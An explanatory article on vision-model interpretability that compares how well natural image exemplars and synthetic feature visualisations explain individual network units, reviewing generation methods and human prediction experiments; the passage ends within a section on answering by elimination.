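# Measuring whether natural exemplars and synthetic visualisations agree on which units are interpretable

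## Two ways to explain a unit, and what it means for them to agree

An image-recognition network is a program that takes in a photograph and returns a label, such as "goldfinch" or "sports car". It does this through many thousands of small calculations. Their details are learned from labelled photographs, not written by a programmer, so nobody knows in advance what any one calculation is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. In vision, researchers often study a network one small part at a time, and each part is usually called a unit.

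Researchers mostly explain units by showing people pictures, either real photographs that activate the unit strongly or images that a computer has generated from scratch to do the same. Some units are easy to understand from such pictures, while others stay obscure. Experiments with human participants can test whether the units that are easy to understand from one kind of picture are also easy to understand from the other.

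### Units and their activations

Most of the networks in these experiments are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across its input and records, at every position, how strongly the filter responds. Each filter therefore produces a map of numbers, high where the image contains whatever the filter picks up and low elsewhere. A filter and its map make up one channel of the layer, and a unit, in this literature, is usually one channel. Its activation on an image is the mean of the map:

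activation = (sum of the values at all positions in the map) ÷ (number of positions)

The mean discards information about location. A map with the value 4 over a quarter of the image and 0 elsewhere gives an activation of 1, the same as a map with 1 everywhere. In layers without such maps, a unit is a single neuron, which already gives one number per image. GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), an older image classifier used in much of this research, has roughly seven thousand units.

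The interest in single units comes partly from neuroscience, where David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied individual cells in the cat's visual cortex in the early 1960s. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued for studying artificial networks the same way and compared this to the arrival of the microscope in biology. They found units in GoogLeNet that respond to curves at a particular angle, and they traced how later parts of the network combine eyes, snout, fur and tongue to detect a dog's head. Each unit computes a weighted sum of units in the layer before it and then sets negative results to zero. A researcher who knows what the earlier units respond to can therefore interpret the weights. For example, a large positive weight from a wheel unit to a car unit means that wheels count as evidence for a car.

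Olah and his co-authors called their own claims speculative, and not everyone accepts that understandable units are the important ones. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) collects doubts, including a 2018 suggestion that easily understood units matter less to a network than the others do.

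### Photographs of birds, pictures of feathers

Suppose a unit responds to feathers. This example comes from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), which also provides the main human data on agreement between the two kinds of picture. A researcher can run ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, through the network and keep the photographs that produce the most extreme activations. These are the unit's natural exemplars. For the feather unit, the strongest exemplars would mostly show birds, so they would also contain beaks, claws, and greenery or blue sky. Someone who looks at nine such photographs cannot tell whether the feathers or something else drives the unit, and could reasonably guess that it responds to birds.

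A synthetic visualisation is meant to remove the ambiguity. The procedure starts from random noise and changes the image in small steps that raise the unit's activation. Reversing the direction of the steps produces an image that lowers it. A beak will appear only if beaks raise the activation. If the method works, a unit that responds to feather texture produces a patch of feathers without a bird. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives the standard argument for the method, which is that optimisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to accompany those causes.

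The same article also describes what photographs do better. Optimisation tends to give one extreme example, while a dataset holds many different ones, at every level of activation. In one case, the plain synthetic image for a GoogLeNet unit contained eyes and downward curves, so a viewer might take the unit for a detector of the tops of dogs' heads. Optimising for several differing images produced some without eyes, and fur texture then looked like the better description. The photographs supported this description, and one of them showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

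Each method partly covers the other's weakness. Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to use both on the same unit, using the synthetic image to establish a causal link and the photographs to test how the unit behaves in practice and whether anything else activates it.

### Units with more than one meaning

Often a unit does respond to something else. One unit in GoogLeNet responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The synthetic images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the unit isn't detecting a shape common to cats and cars. Units like this are called polysemantic. They make a network's weights harder to read, because a connection between two units with five meanings each could represent any of twenty-five connections between meanings.

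The best-known explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of feathers, and the network stores it as a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a particular mixture of units. A layer with 500 units can have at most 500 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores 2,000 features, some directions must overlap, and many units will contribute to several features. This can work because most features are absent from most images, so overlapping features seldom interfere with each other.

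Polysemantic units can also arise without superposition. For example, a layer might have two units and two features, feathers and wheels, where feathers raise both units equally and wheels raise unit 1 and lower unit 2 by the same amount. The two feature directions are at right angles and there are no more features than units, so the layer has no superposition, yet unit 1 responds to both feathers and wheels. This is why Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of features rather than the behaviour of single units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also warns against inferring superposition from polysemantic units alone.

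With either method, single units may be the wrong things to explain. Many researchers now train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active parts. They then study the directions it finds, which are often easier to interpret than units. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their own study assumes features line up with units. They note that people shown pictures of a unit predict its behaviour better than chance, which suggests the assumption is not entirely misguided but doesn't rule out other ways of storing features.

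Polysemantic units are likely to cause problems when comparing explanation methods. Nine photographs that strongly activate the cat-and-car unit may well include both cats and cars, while a single synthetic image may show only one of them or a blend that resembles neither.

### From "understandable" to a number

Comparing the methods unit by unit requires a measure of how well people understand a unit. Philosophers have had little success in stating necessary and sufficient conditions for everyday concepts, and "interpretable" is probably just as hard to define. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) takes a pragmatic approach and treats interpretability as whatever an experiment on human judgement measures.

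In the experiment, people study the pictures that explain a unit and then predict which of two new photographs activates it more, so guessing gives 50%. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers. If 27 of 30 answers are correct when the explanation uses photographs, the unit's natural score is 90%. If 21 of 30 are correct with synthetic images, its synthetic score is 70%.

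Prediction is a fairly modest standard of understanding. A participant who mistakes the feather unit for a bird unit will still get most answers right, because most photographs with a lot of feathers show birds. A high score shows that the pictures helped people predict, but not that people identified what activates the unit.

The two methods agree to the extent that ranking a network's units by natural score gives the same order as ranking them by synthetic score. Spearman correlation measures this agreement on a scale from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order).

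### Average help, ranking and content

Three similar questions about the two methods need separate answers: which method helps people more on average, whether both rank the units in the same order, and whether both show the same thing.

There is clear evidence that photographs help people more on average than synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues tested people on GoogLeNet and found that they answered correctly 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to chance with no explanation. Participants who saw photographs were also faster and more confident. These results surprised the experimenters, who had included photographs only as a simple baseline. The test may have given photographs an unfair advantage, since participants also had to choose between photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend testing on natural images because people want to know how a network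 behaves on them. Zimmermann and colleagues later found that photographs helped more in every network for which they made both kinds of explanation.

The average difference between natural and synthetic scores doesn't show whether the two methods rank units in the same order. Suppose three units have natural scores of 95%, 85% and 75%. Their synthetic scores could be 80%, 70% and 60%, or they could be 60%, 70% and 80%. The natural scores are 15 points higher on average in both cases, but the Spearman correlation is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Among the seven real networks that Zimmermann and colleagues could compare, they found a moderate correlation between the two scores in a few and no general trend.

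Whether the two explanations show the same content is a separate question. For the feather unit, photographs of birds and a synthetic patch of plumage could both lead to excellent predictions, so the unit would rank near the top on both lists even though the pictures have little in common. Scores can also differ when the content is the same, because a synthetic image may show the right thing in a form too distorted for anyone to recognise.

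*VITAL* (2025), which introduces a newer technique for making synthetic images, compares content more directly. In its user study, 58 participants rated how well the synthetic images for a unit inside the network reflected photographs that strongly activate it. The new technique received roughly ten times as many high ratings as the methods it was compared with. A poor match between the two kinds of picture is therefore partly due to the technique and not necessarily to the unit.

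*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network processes synthetic images as it does photographs. The study made a synthetic image for each unit in GoogLeNet's final layer, where each unit stands for one known class, and checked whether, for example, the synthetic cat image activated earlier layers in the way that cat photographs do. Through about the first two thirds of the network, the activations for cat photographs differed from those for the synthetic cat roughly as much as they differed from those for photographs of other classes. The resemblance grew only in the last third. This raises serious doubts about whether synthetic images explain how a network handles photographs. It is weaker evidence about human scores, because a person can see a cat in an image that the network processes in an unusual way, and because the test covered only final-layer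 units in a single network.

### What depends on the answer

If the two rankings agreed closely, one could fairly call a unit interpretable without naming the method. The method would affect how high the scores were, but it would hardly change which units scored highest. If the rankings agree only loosely, and measurement noise does not fully explain the disagreement, then one needs to specify whether a unit is interpretable from photographs or from synthetic images.

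Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) write in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* that their automated score, built to stand in for human participants, is "not a general property of a unit" and depends on the explanation method. They add that one could define a general score by combining several methods. A combined score would hide differences between the methods, however. A unit that scores 95% with natural exemplars and 55% with synthetic images has the same average as a unit that scores 75% with both, but a researcher who has only synthetic images would much prefer the second unit. This matters in practice if developers train networks to be more interpretable, which is one of the uses they have in mind for an automated score. A network trained to score well with photographs might be no clearer to someone who looks at synthetic images.

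Even "from photographs" may not be specific enough, because it doesn't say which photographs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that language model neurons that looked interpretable from their strongest inputs in one dataset seemed to do something completely different in another. The same could happen in vision models.

Some recent work shows people both kinds of explanation together. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) explained each sparse autoencoder feature with one synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active in them. This is sensible if the aim is to give people the best chance of understanding a feature. But the resulting score measures how well the combination works, so it doesn't show whether the photographs alone would have been enough.

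## Preparing the two sets of explanation images

A unit's natural and synthetic scores depend on the pictures that people see. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, an explanation consists of eighteen reference images, nine that activate the unit strongly and nine that push its activation as low as possible. The reference images are either all photographs or all synthetic. Participants then choose between two new photographs, called the query images.

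### Photographs from the two ends of a ranking

To find natural exemplars, researchers sort a whole dataset by the unit's average activation on each photograph. Borowski and colleagues first resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and cropped it to the central 224 by 224. They read the activations before the network sets negative values to zero, because otherwise many photographs could tie at zero and the bottom of the ranking would be arbitrary.

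Researchers build several trials per unit, each with its own pictures, so that a unit's score doesn't depend on a single set of nine photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues spread the strongest photographs evenly across trials, because giving the first trial the top nine and the second trial the next nine would leave later trials with weaker explanations. To build t trials, they take the 9 × t strongest photographs as candidate reference images and the next t as query images. They then split the candidates by rank into nine groups of t photographs and give each trial one random photograph from every group, without repeats.

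With t = 20, for example, the images ranked 1 to 180 serve as references and those ranked 181 to 200 as queries. Each trial contains one reference image from ranks 1 to 20, one from ranks 21 to 40, and so on up to ranks 161 to 180, so all trials cover the same range of activations. The same procedure at the other end of the ranking supplies the weakly activating images. Zimmermann and colleagues built 20 trials per unit this way and used ten of them.

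Borowski and colleagues had used a similar scheme and later found a small bug. Their code drew on 110 different photographs instead of the intended 200. The pictures were less varied as a result, but all of them still came from the extreme end of the ranking.

How extreme an exemplar is also depends on the size of the dataset. Borowski and colleagues searched the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set, where the top 200 make up 0.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues searched the training set, where the top 200 make up less than 0.02%. A follow-up to the first study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), used a random half of the training set to save computing time. If a unit responds to something rare, a small dataset may hold too few good examples to use as reference images.

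### Climbing from noise

To turn random noise into a synthetic image, a program works out for each pixel how much the unit's activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Together these numbers form the gradient, and the program changes the whole image a little in the direction that raises the activation fastest:

new image = old image + step size × gradient of the activation

The network stays fixed throughout. Repeating this step many times is called gradient ascent, and using it to raise a unit's activation as high as possible is called activation maximisation.

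According to *Feature Visualization*, the procedure on its own fills the image with fine, high-frequency patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly in ways that cause a network to make mistakes. The high-frequency patterns appear to come partly from layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, because these layers leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

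Practical methods therefore restrict the image, with restrictions that range from weak to strong. A fairly weak one penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also discourages real edges. Another requires the image to keep activating the unit after small shifts and rotations. A stronger restriction uses a second model, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic. This gives the most lifelike pictures but makes it hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model. The strongest restriction permits only images from the dataset, which produces natural exemplars, so the two kinds of explanation lie at opposite ends of a single scale.

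*Feature Visualization*, whose recipe the human experiments build on, combines random transformations with a change of coordinates. The program describes the image as a sum of waves ranging from coarse to fine, and adjusts these instead of the pixels, after scaling them so that all frequencies carry equal energy. It also separates colours that tend to vary together in photographs. These changes alter the direction of steepest ascent and reduce high-frequency noise in the resulting images.

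The optimisation takes 2,560 steps. At each step, the program adds a 16-pixel border, shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the border. Only a pattern that survives these changes can keep raising the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and their co-authors warned in 2021 that such restrictions may also influence how faithfully the image shows what activates the unit.

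### Making nine pictures differ

Nine climbs towards the same goal can produce nine nearly identical pictures. That would be a poor explanation of a polysemantic unit, so the program creates all nine together and rewards them for being different. For images x₁ to x₉, it maximises

Σᵢ a(T(xᵢ)) − λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(Gᵢ, Gⱼ)

Here, a is the unit's activation, T is the random transformation at that step, and λ is the diversity weight, which sets how heavily diversity counts relative to activation. For the weakly activating pictures, the program lowers the activation but still rewards diversity.

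Gᵢ is the Gram matrix of image i, an idea from research on imitating artistic styles. It records which channels of a layer are active in the same places. To fill in the entry for channels p and q, the program multiplies their values at each position and adds up the products:

Gᵢ[p, q] = Σ over positions of (value of channel p) × (value of channel q)

If one channel responds to stripes and another responds to orange, the entry for the pair is large when orange stripes appear anywhere in the image. The cosine, cos(Gᵢ, Gⱼ), compares two such matrices and equals 1 when they have the same pattern. Nine identical images would have a similarity of 1 for each of the 72 ordered pairs, so they would receive the full penalty of 72λ.

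*Feature Visualization* reports that the diversity term, which pushes the images to differ, can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, and may separate the images in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to balls, it will not necessarily produce a football in one image and a golf ball in another. Borowski and colleagues describe a unit in an early layer of GoogLeNet that seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. The difference was surprisingly clear in the photographs but surprisingly unclear in the synthetic images. They suspected that the diversity term contributed to this, along with settings that had not been adapted to the layer.

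### Tuning the process for each unit

Most earlier work on synthetic images had used GoogLeNet, and researchers had tuned their settings to it. Zimmermann and colleagues found that two of these settings, the number of optimisation steps and the diversity weight, did not transfer well to other networks. The study's first authors judged the best values by eye, and in extreme cases these differed even between two units in the same layer. Any fixed choice would have favoured some networks over others. The two settings also depend on each other, because a larger diversity weight slows the optimisation and so requires more steps.

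Zimmermann and colleagues therefore use the size of the gradient to determine when to stop. The program takes at least 2,500 steps and records the gradient's size at each one. The gradient usually shrinks as the optimisation approaches a peak, so the program averages the gradient's size over a long window of steps and stops once the average for the latest window is larger than the average for the previous one.

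To set the diversity weight, they look for the largest value that still gives sufficiently strong images:

1. Record the highest and lowest activations that any photograph in the dataset produces.
2. Generate images without the diversity term and confirm that they exceed the photographs.
3. Try a diversity weight of 1, then 10, then 100, and so on, until the images no longer match the strongest photograph.
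4. Search between the last weight that worked and the first that failed, halving the interval six times.
5. Keep the images from the largest weight that worked.

Suppose that weights of 1, 10 and 100 work and 1,000 fails. Halving the interval from 100 to 1,000 six times narrows it to a width of about 14. The program has then generated eleven batches of images, including the first run without diversity. A batch took between two and 90 minutes on the graphics card in the study, so the strongly activating pictures for this one unit would need between 22 minutes and 16.5 hours. Layers with many channels take longest, because doubling the number of channels quadruples the size of the Gram matrix.

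With this procedure, every network's synthetic images activate their units at least as strongly as the best photograph does, so the images are comparable across networks in that respect. The transformations and the rest of the recipe stay the same, so networks unlike GoogLeNet may still be at a disadvantage. The procedure also makes each unit's images as varied as possible, even if the unit responds to only one thing. For such units, the extra variety may distract people more than it informs them.

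### A mismatch in activation strength

The search sets a minimum activation for synthetic images but no maximum. In the GoogLeNet experiments of Borowski and colleagues, synthetic images almost always activated units about ten times as strongly as the natural exemplars did. The two sets therefore differed in activation strength as well as image type.

Borowski and colleagues tried to remedy this by stopping the optimisation as soon as the synthetic image's activation matched that of the photographs. The resulting images looked no more like photographs than before, their colours had much less contrast, and they hardly resembled meaningful features. With this method, an image reaches the activation of a strongly activating photograph before it contains anything a person could recognise. Experimenters who want recognisable synthetic images therefore have to accept activations far beyond those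 of any photograph, and the pattern that produces such an activation may not be the one that distinguishes the two query images.

Synthetic images can also activate a unit less strongly than its top photographs do. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer made synthetic images for 90 units inside ResNet50, a deeper network than GoogLeNet, and compared their activations with those of each unit's top 50 photographs. Images from the wave-based method of 2017 produced a higher activation than a photograph only about 31% of the time. They ran this method with fixed settings and fewer transformations than the original, so the result is further evidence that settings matter. Many of these images would have failed the test that Zimmermann and colleagues applied to theirs.

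### Vision transformers and a fixed spectrum

Two of the nine networks in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues have no scores for synthetic images. Both are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches as a sequence. The usual method produced no coherent images for them. Ghiasi and colleagues had published an adaptation that seemed to work, but one of its steps adds large amounts of noise to the image. Zimmermann and colleagues considered this closer to a random search for activating images than to optimisation. When they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible again, so they tested the transformers with photographs only. The scores are missing because there was no acceptable method, so their absence is not evidence about whether the units are interpretable.

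In the same year, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) made synthetic images for all 1,000 output classes of a vision transformer and measured how much of each wave the images contained (*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*). The images had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. They did not see this excess in older networks, and they suggest the cause is that the scaling in the 2017 recipe stops working when a network is too deep.

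Their method, MACO, forces the balance of coarse and fine waves to be natural. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. People recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO therefore sets the magnitudes to their average over a set of photographs and adjusts only the phases:

maximise over φ: the average of a(T(F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})))

Here r contains the fixed magnitudes, φ contains the phases, F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and the average is over random transformations T. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need to weigh a penalty against the activation. Random crops and added noise are enough as transformations, whereas the standard software for the older method uses ten. The optimisation takes 256 steps.

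Synthetic images that look more natural activate the network less. When Fel and colleagues removed the transparency mask (a finishing step that hides unimportant areas), the crops and the noise one after another, the activation of a class unit rose from about 5 to almost 12, while the images' distance from real photographs on a standard measure rose from 211 to 325. They also concede that a realistic image need not be a good explanation. A network may rely on something that photographs seldom contain, and a method that forces images to have a natural spectrum could hide it. Still, people predicted the behaviour of output units better with MACO images than with the older ones, although that test used a different task.

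Some recent work still uses methods that predate MACO. *SALVE* (2025) visualises sparse autoencoder features by optimising pixels from noise, with random transformations and penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO, but maximises the summed activation of a group of neurons instead of that of a single neuron.

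### Generators that borrow from photographs

*VITAL* optimises a synthetic image to resemble real patches in its activations, rather than to maximise the unit's activation. It collects the 50 image patches that activate a unit most strongly, each from a different photograph, and adjusts the synthetic image until its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of the patches. It compares the distributions by sorting the values in each channel and matching them in order of size. This penalises a synthetic image filled with a feather pattern, for example, because the feather channel will be high almost everywhere, while in real patches it may be high in only a few places. *VITAL* also weights the activations by how much they contribute to the unit's activation. Grass may appear in many of the patches for a beak unit, but it contributes little, so it should mostly disappear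 from the synthetic image.

In the comparison on ResNet50, *VITAL* images activated the unit more strongly than a top photograph about 56% of the time, against 26% for MACO, so their activations were close to those of natural exemplars. This largely removes the mismatch in strength, but it makes agreement harder to measure. A *VITAL* image is built from the unit's natural exemplars, so if its scores agreed better with the natural scores, the reason might be that both explanations share the same source material, including its misleading parts.

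Other recent methods take their realism from diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) leaves the diffusion model Stable Diffusion unchanged and optimises the text prompt until the resulting image activates the chosen neurons. This can only produce what a prompt can describe. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that many features are too fine-grained or too hard to put into words for that. Their own method, EnergyDPS, does without text and nudges the image towards higher activation at every step of the noise removal. It aims to draw images with probability

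q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of image x under the diffusion model, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets the strength of the nudge. With β = 0 the method produces ordinary images. As β grows, strongly activating images become more likely, but they still have to be plausible as photographs.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) mixes the two kinds of explanation. It presents strongly and weakly activating images alongside reconstructions that show what changes when the feature is turned down or up. These reconstructions are synthetic, but they are meant to illustrate the effect of a change rather than the feature's most extreme stimulus.

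### Disagreement among synthetic methods

A "synthetic score" therefore depends on the method used to generate the images. Zhou and colleagues tested how much the method matters on 100 features from DINOv3, a recent vision model. They compared MACO, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer, which like *DEXTER* works through prompts, and tuned each so that its images activated a feature about as strongly as the top four photographs did. Four people then rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared idea. The average was 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS. Synthetic images can evidently match photographs in activation and still be fairly clear if a strong model of natural images helps to produce them. However, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, this model may bias the explanation towards whatever looks natural.

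These averages don't show whether the methods also rank features differently, which matters for agreement. The same study's results for two individual features suggest that they may. On an automatic measure of image quality, MACO scored 8.2 on feature 9863 and 3.8 on feature 4831, while DiffExplainer scored 3.9 and 5.2, so the two methods put the features in opposite orders. On a second quality measure, the order was the same for both methods. Two features are very few, and image quality is only a proxy for how well people understand a feature. Still, a low correlation between natural scores and the scores from one synthetic method would not show that the correlation would be as low for every other synthetic method. The human scores for the seven networks all come from the 2017 recipe, with the diversity weight tuned for each unit.

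## Testing people with each kind of image

An experimenter can show people either set of reference images and measure how well they then predict the unit's behaviour. Borowski and colleagues designed the forced-choice task that most of this research uses, and the main human data on agreement come from a later version of it.

### One trial

Each trial concerns a single unit. The nine weakly activating reference images are on the left side of the screen and the nine strongly activating ones are on the right. The two query images are between them, one above the other. One query image comes from the top of the unit's activation ranking and the other from the bottom, and the participant must pick the one that belongs with the right-hand set. Each query image has the numbers 1, 2 and 3 beside it. Clicking a number records both the choice and the participant's confidence, from 1 (not confident)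 to 3 (very confident). The screen then shows the correct answer.

For the feather unit, the natural exemplars might be nine birds on the right and a mixture of roads, keyboards and kitchen tiles on the left, with a parrot and a lorry as the query images. With synthetic visualisations, the query images are still photographs, but the right-hand set contains nine patches of something like plumage and the left-hand set contains the patterns that lower the activation most. The participant has to connect an artificial texture with a photograph of a parrot.

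People can do this task without knowing what a unit is. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that a computer program had favourite images, and asked which of the two query images would be another favourite. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked only which query image matched the right-hand references better. They gave no advice about colours or shapes because it could have biased the results.

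Both teams made the task as easy as they could by taking query images from the extreme ends of the ranking. Accuracy drops sharply when the query images are less extreme, so the scores measure how well people predict a unit's response under favourable conditions.

### Average accuracy with photographs and synthetic images

In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, ten people who already knew about convolutional networks judged 45 GoogLeNet units in a darkened laboratory. They averaged 92% correct with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. The near-chance result without reference images is an important check, because if people could tell from the two query photographs alone which one a unit prefers, high scores would have little to do with the reference images.

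In a second experiment, 23 people, 13 of them new to the subject, were 91% accurate with photographs and 72% accurate with synthetic images. The newcomers did about as well as the specialists, which suggested that crowdworkers could take the test. In their 2021 follow-up, Zimmermann and colleagues confirmed this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. With 130 people for each kind of image, accuracy was 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images.

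The average was higher for photographs than for synthetic images in all three experiments. It stayed fairly high for photographs but fell from 82% to 65% for synthetic images. The experiments used different people and different selections of units, so it's hard to say what caused the fall.

The second laboratory experiment also varied how many reference images people saw. People shown a single strongly activating image scored 73% when it was a photograph and 64% when it was synthetic. Showing all eighteen images instead of one raised scores by 18 percentage points for photographs but only 8 for synthetic images. This may be because viewers can see what the varied scenes in nine photographs have in common, whereas nine synthetic images often repeat the same strange pattern.

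These experiments were too small to rank individual units. In the first one, each unit received ten answers per method, so its score could only move in steps of 10 percentage points. For one unit, four of the ten participants answered correctly with synthetic images and nine with photographs. For another, the results were reversed. We would expect such differences if the methods disagreed about which units are clear. However, even if people's true accuracy on a unit is 80%, its measured score will vary by about 13 points (one standard deviation) between sets of ten answers, so a few large differences among 45 units may be partly due to chance.

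### Scores for individual units

The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues collected enough answers to give each unit a usable score. It covered nine networks, with 84 units from each. The experimenters chose each unit by picking a layer at random, then a unit at random within it. Later layers of convolutional networks usually contain more units, so drawing from all units at once would have produced a sample dominated by late layers. However, this method over-represents units from small layers, so any result for the 84 units describes an average across layers rather than across all the network's units.

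Each unit received 30 answers per explanation method, because three people answered each of its ten trials. A participant completed 40 such trials and never saw the same unit twice. The numbers fit together as follows:

84 units × 30 answers = 2,520 answers = 63 participants × 40 trials

Zimmermann and colleagues recruited 63 people in this way for each combination of network and method. For the seven networks with both natural and synthetic scores, 2,520 answers per combination gives 7 × 2 × 2,520 = 35,280 answers.

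They arrived at these numbers through a power analysis, which is a calculation of how much data a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. They began with a pilot in which the first authors and other members of their laboratory compared GoogLeNet with a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. The average scores of the two networks differed by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15 points among units, and the experimenters judged a difference of that size to be large enough to matter in practice. The standardised effect size is

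10 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.67

The study would need at least 86 units per network to have a 95% chance of detecting such an effect at a significance level of 0.01.

The number of answers per unit came from a separate calculation. If people answer correctly with probability p, the share of correct answers among n independent answers has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The experimenters accepted a standard deviation of up to 10 percentage points and chose to use 30 answers. This gives a standard deviation of about 7 points for p = 0.8 and about 9 for p = 0.5, where the uncertainty is greatest. With 86 units, the study would have needed 64.5 participants per condition, so they used 84 units instead.

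The formula is slightly optimistic for this design because the 30 answers aren't fully independent. The three people who answer the same trial see the same pictures, so an unusually confusing pair of query images will mislead all three. The power analysis ensured that the study could detect a 10-point difference between the averages of two networks, but a sample of that size can still leave considerable uncertainty about a rank correlation between two sets of unit scores.

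### Filtering out careless answers

Crowdworkers earn money for each task they finish, so some will click through without looking. Their answers pull a unit's score towards 50% and add noise, which tends to make the two rankings look less alike than they are.

Zimmermann and colleagues admitted only workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% or higher, from six countries where they could expect good English. Participants had to pass practice trials before the real ones began. The researchers scattered five catch trials with obvious answers among the 40 real trials and excluded anyone who got more than one wrong. They also excluded people who spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions, took less than 135 or more than 2,500 seconds on the whole task, or chose the same position, upper or lower, in more than 90% of trials. They kept recruiting until 63 people had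 passed every check.

The filter passed 76,000 of the 133,310 answers. Of the rest, 10,570 failed only because a technical fault had let some workers take part more than once.

The team published the answers as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (IMI, 2023). Each entry contains a person's choice, confidence rating and reaction time. The dataset also includes the query images and explanations for 767 units. Answers that failed the quality checks are in a separate file. The first release, in July 2023, had somewhat fewer answers than the final paper reports. Because IMI contains individual answers, other researchers can recalculate the unit scores or split a unit's answers in half to see how consistent they are.

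Testing whole networks this way would be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing every unit in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000, compared with the around $12,000 they spent on their entire study.

### The same people or different people

Borowski and colleagues tested every participant with both kinds of reference image. This design needs fewer people, because someone who is unusually good at the task raises both averages and has little effect on the difference between them. They alternated blocks of natural and synthetic trials and varied which kind came first, so that practice would not favour either kind.

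Memory is harder to deal with, because a participant who has just seen nine birds for a unit will more easily recognise plumage in its synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues used different query photographs each time the same unit came up, but participants could still use what they had already learned about the unit. When the team repeated a few trials at the end of the first experiment, many participants said they remembered them.

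In the 2021 follow-up, each participant saw only one kind of reference image. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that this suits short online sessions and lets researchers add another explanation method later without repeating the earlier trials. The 2023 study also used separate groups.

Separate groups also help when measuring agreement. If people carried knowledge of a unit from the photographs over to the synthetic images, its two scores would move closer together, and the correlation would partly reflect memory. Differences in skill could have a similar effect. In the 2023 study, each person judged only 40 of a network's 84 units, so some units happened to get better judges than others. If the same people had judged the same units under both methods, a unit with good judges would have scored higher on both. With separate groups, this luck affects each score independently and makes the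 rankings look less similar. That is a smaller problem, because researchers can estimate independent noise and correct for it, whereas a correlation created by memory or shared judges is hard to separate from a real one.

Even when different people see each kind of image, the two conditions share some features. Both use query photographs from the same two ends of the unit's ranking, and both show participants a set of weakly activating references. These shared features can help people answer correctly without understanding what activates the unit.

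### Answering by elimination

A participant choosing between two query images can answer correctly by ruling one out. If the weakly activating references show a lot of corn and one of the query images also shows corn, the participant can reject that image and choose the other without knowing what the strongly activating references have in common. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a trial of this kind, in which it is hard to say what the unit detects, although it is clearly not corn.

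A few participants in the laboratory experiments had discovered the strategy years earlier. They told Borowski and colleagues in interviews afterwards that the correct choice was trivial whenever they could easily identify the weakly activating query image. Many newcomers said the feedback after each trial helped them learn new strategies. Participants in the 2023 study also received feedback on every trial, so they had 40 chances to learn that elimination works.

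In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) adapted the task to test whether people find single units or learned directions in a layer's activations easier to understand. They identified a "semantic confound" in the task, introduced a control to reduce it, and varied how they chose the contrasting images on the left.

In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues measured the problem directly by keeping the weakly activating references but replacing the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, around position 25,000 of 50,000. These middle-ranked photographs contain almost no information about what the unit responds to, so a person who relied on them alone would be right about half the time. The 62 participants tested on ResNet-50 answered correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials, and the 46 tested on ViT-B/32,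 a vision transformer, did so in 53.6% of 1,840. Both results are significantly above 50%.

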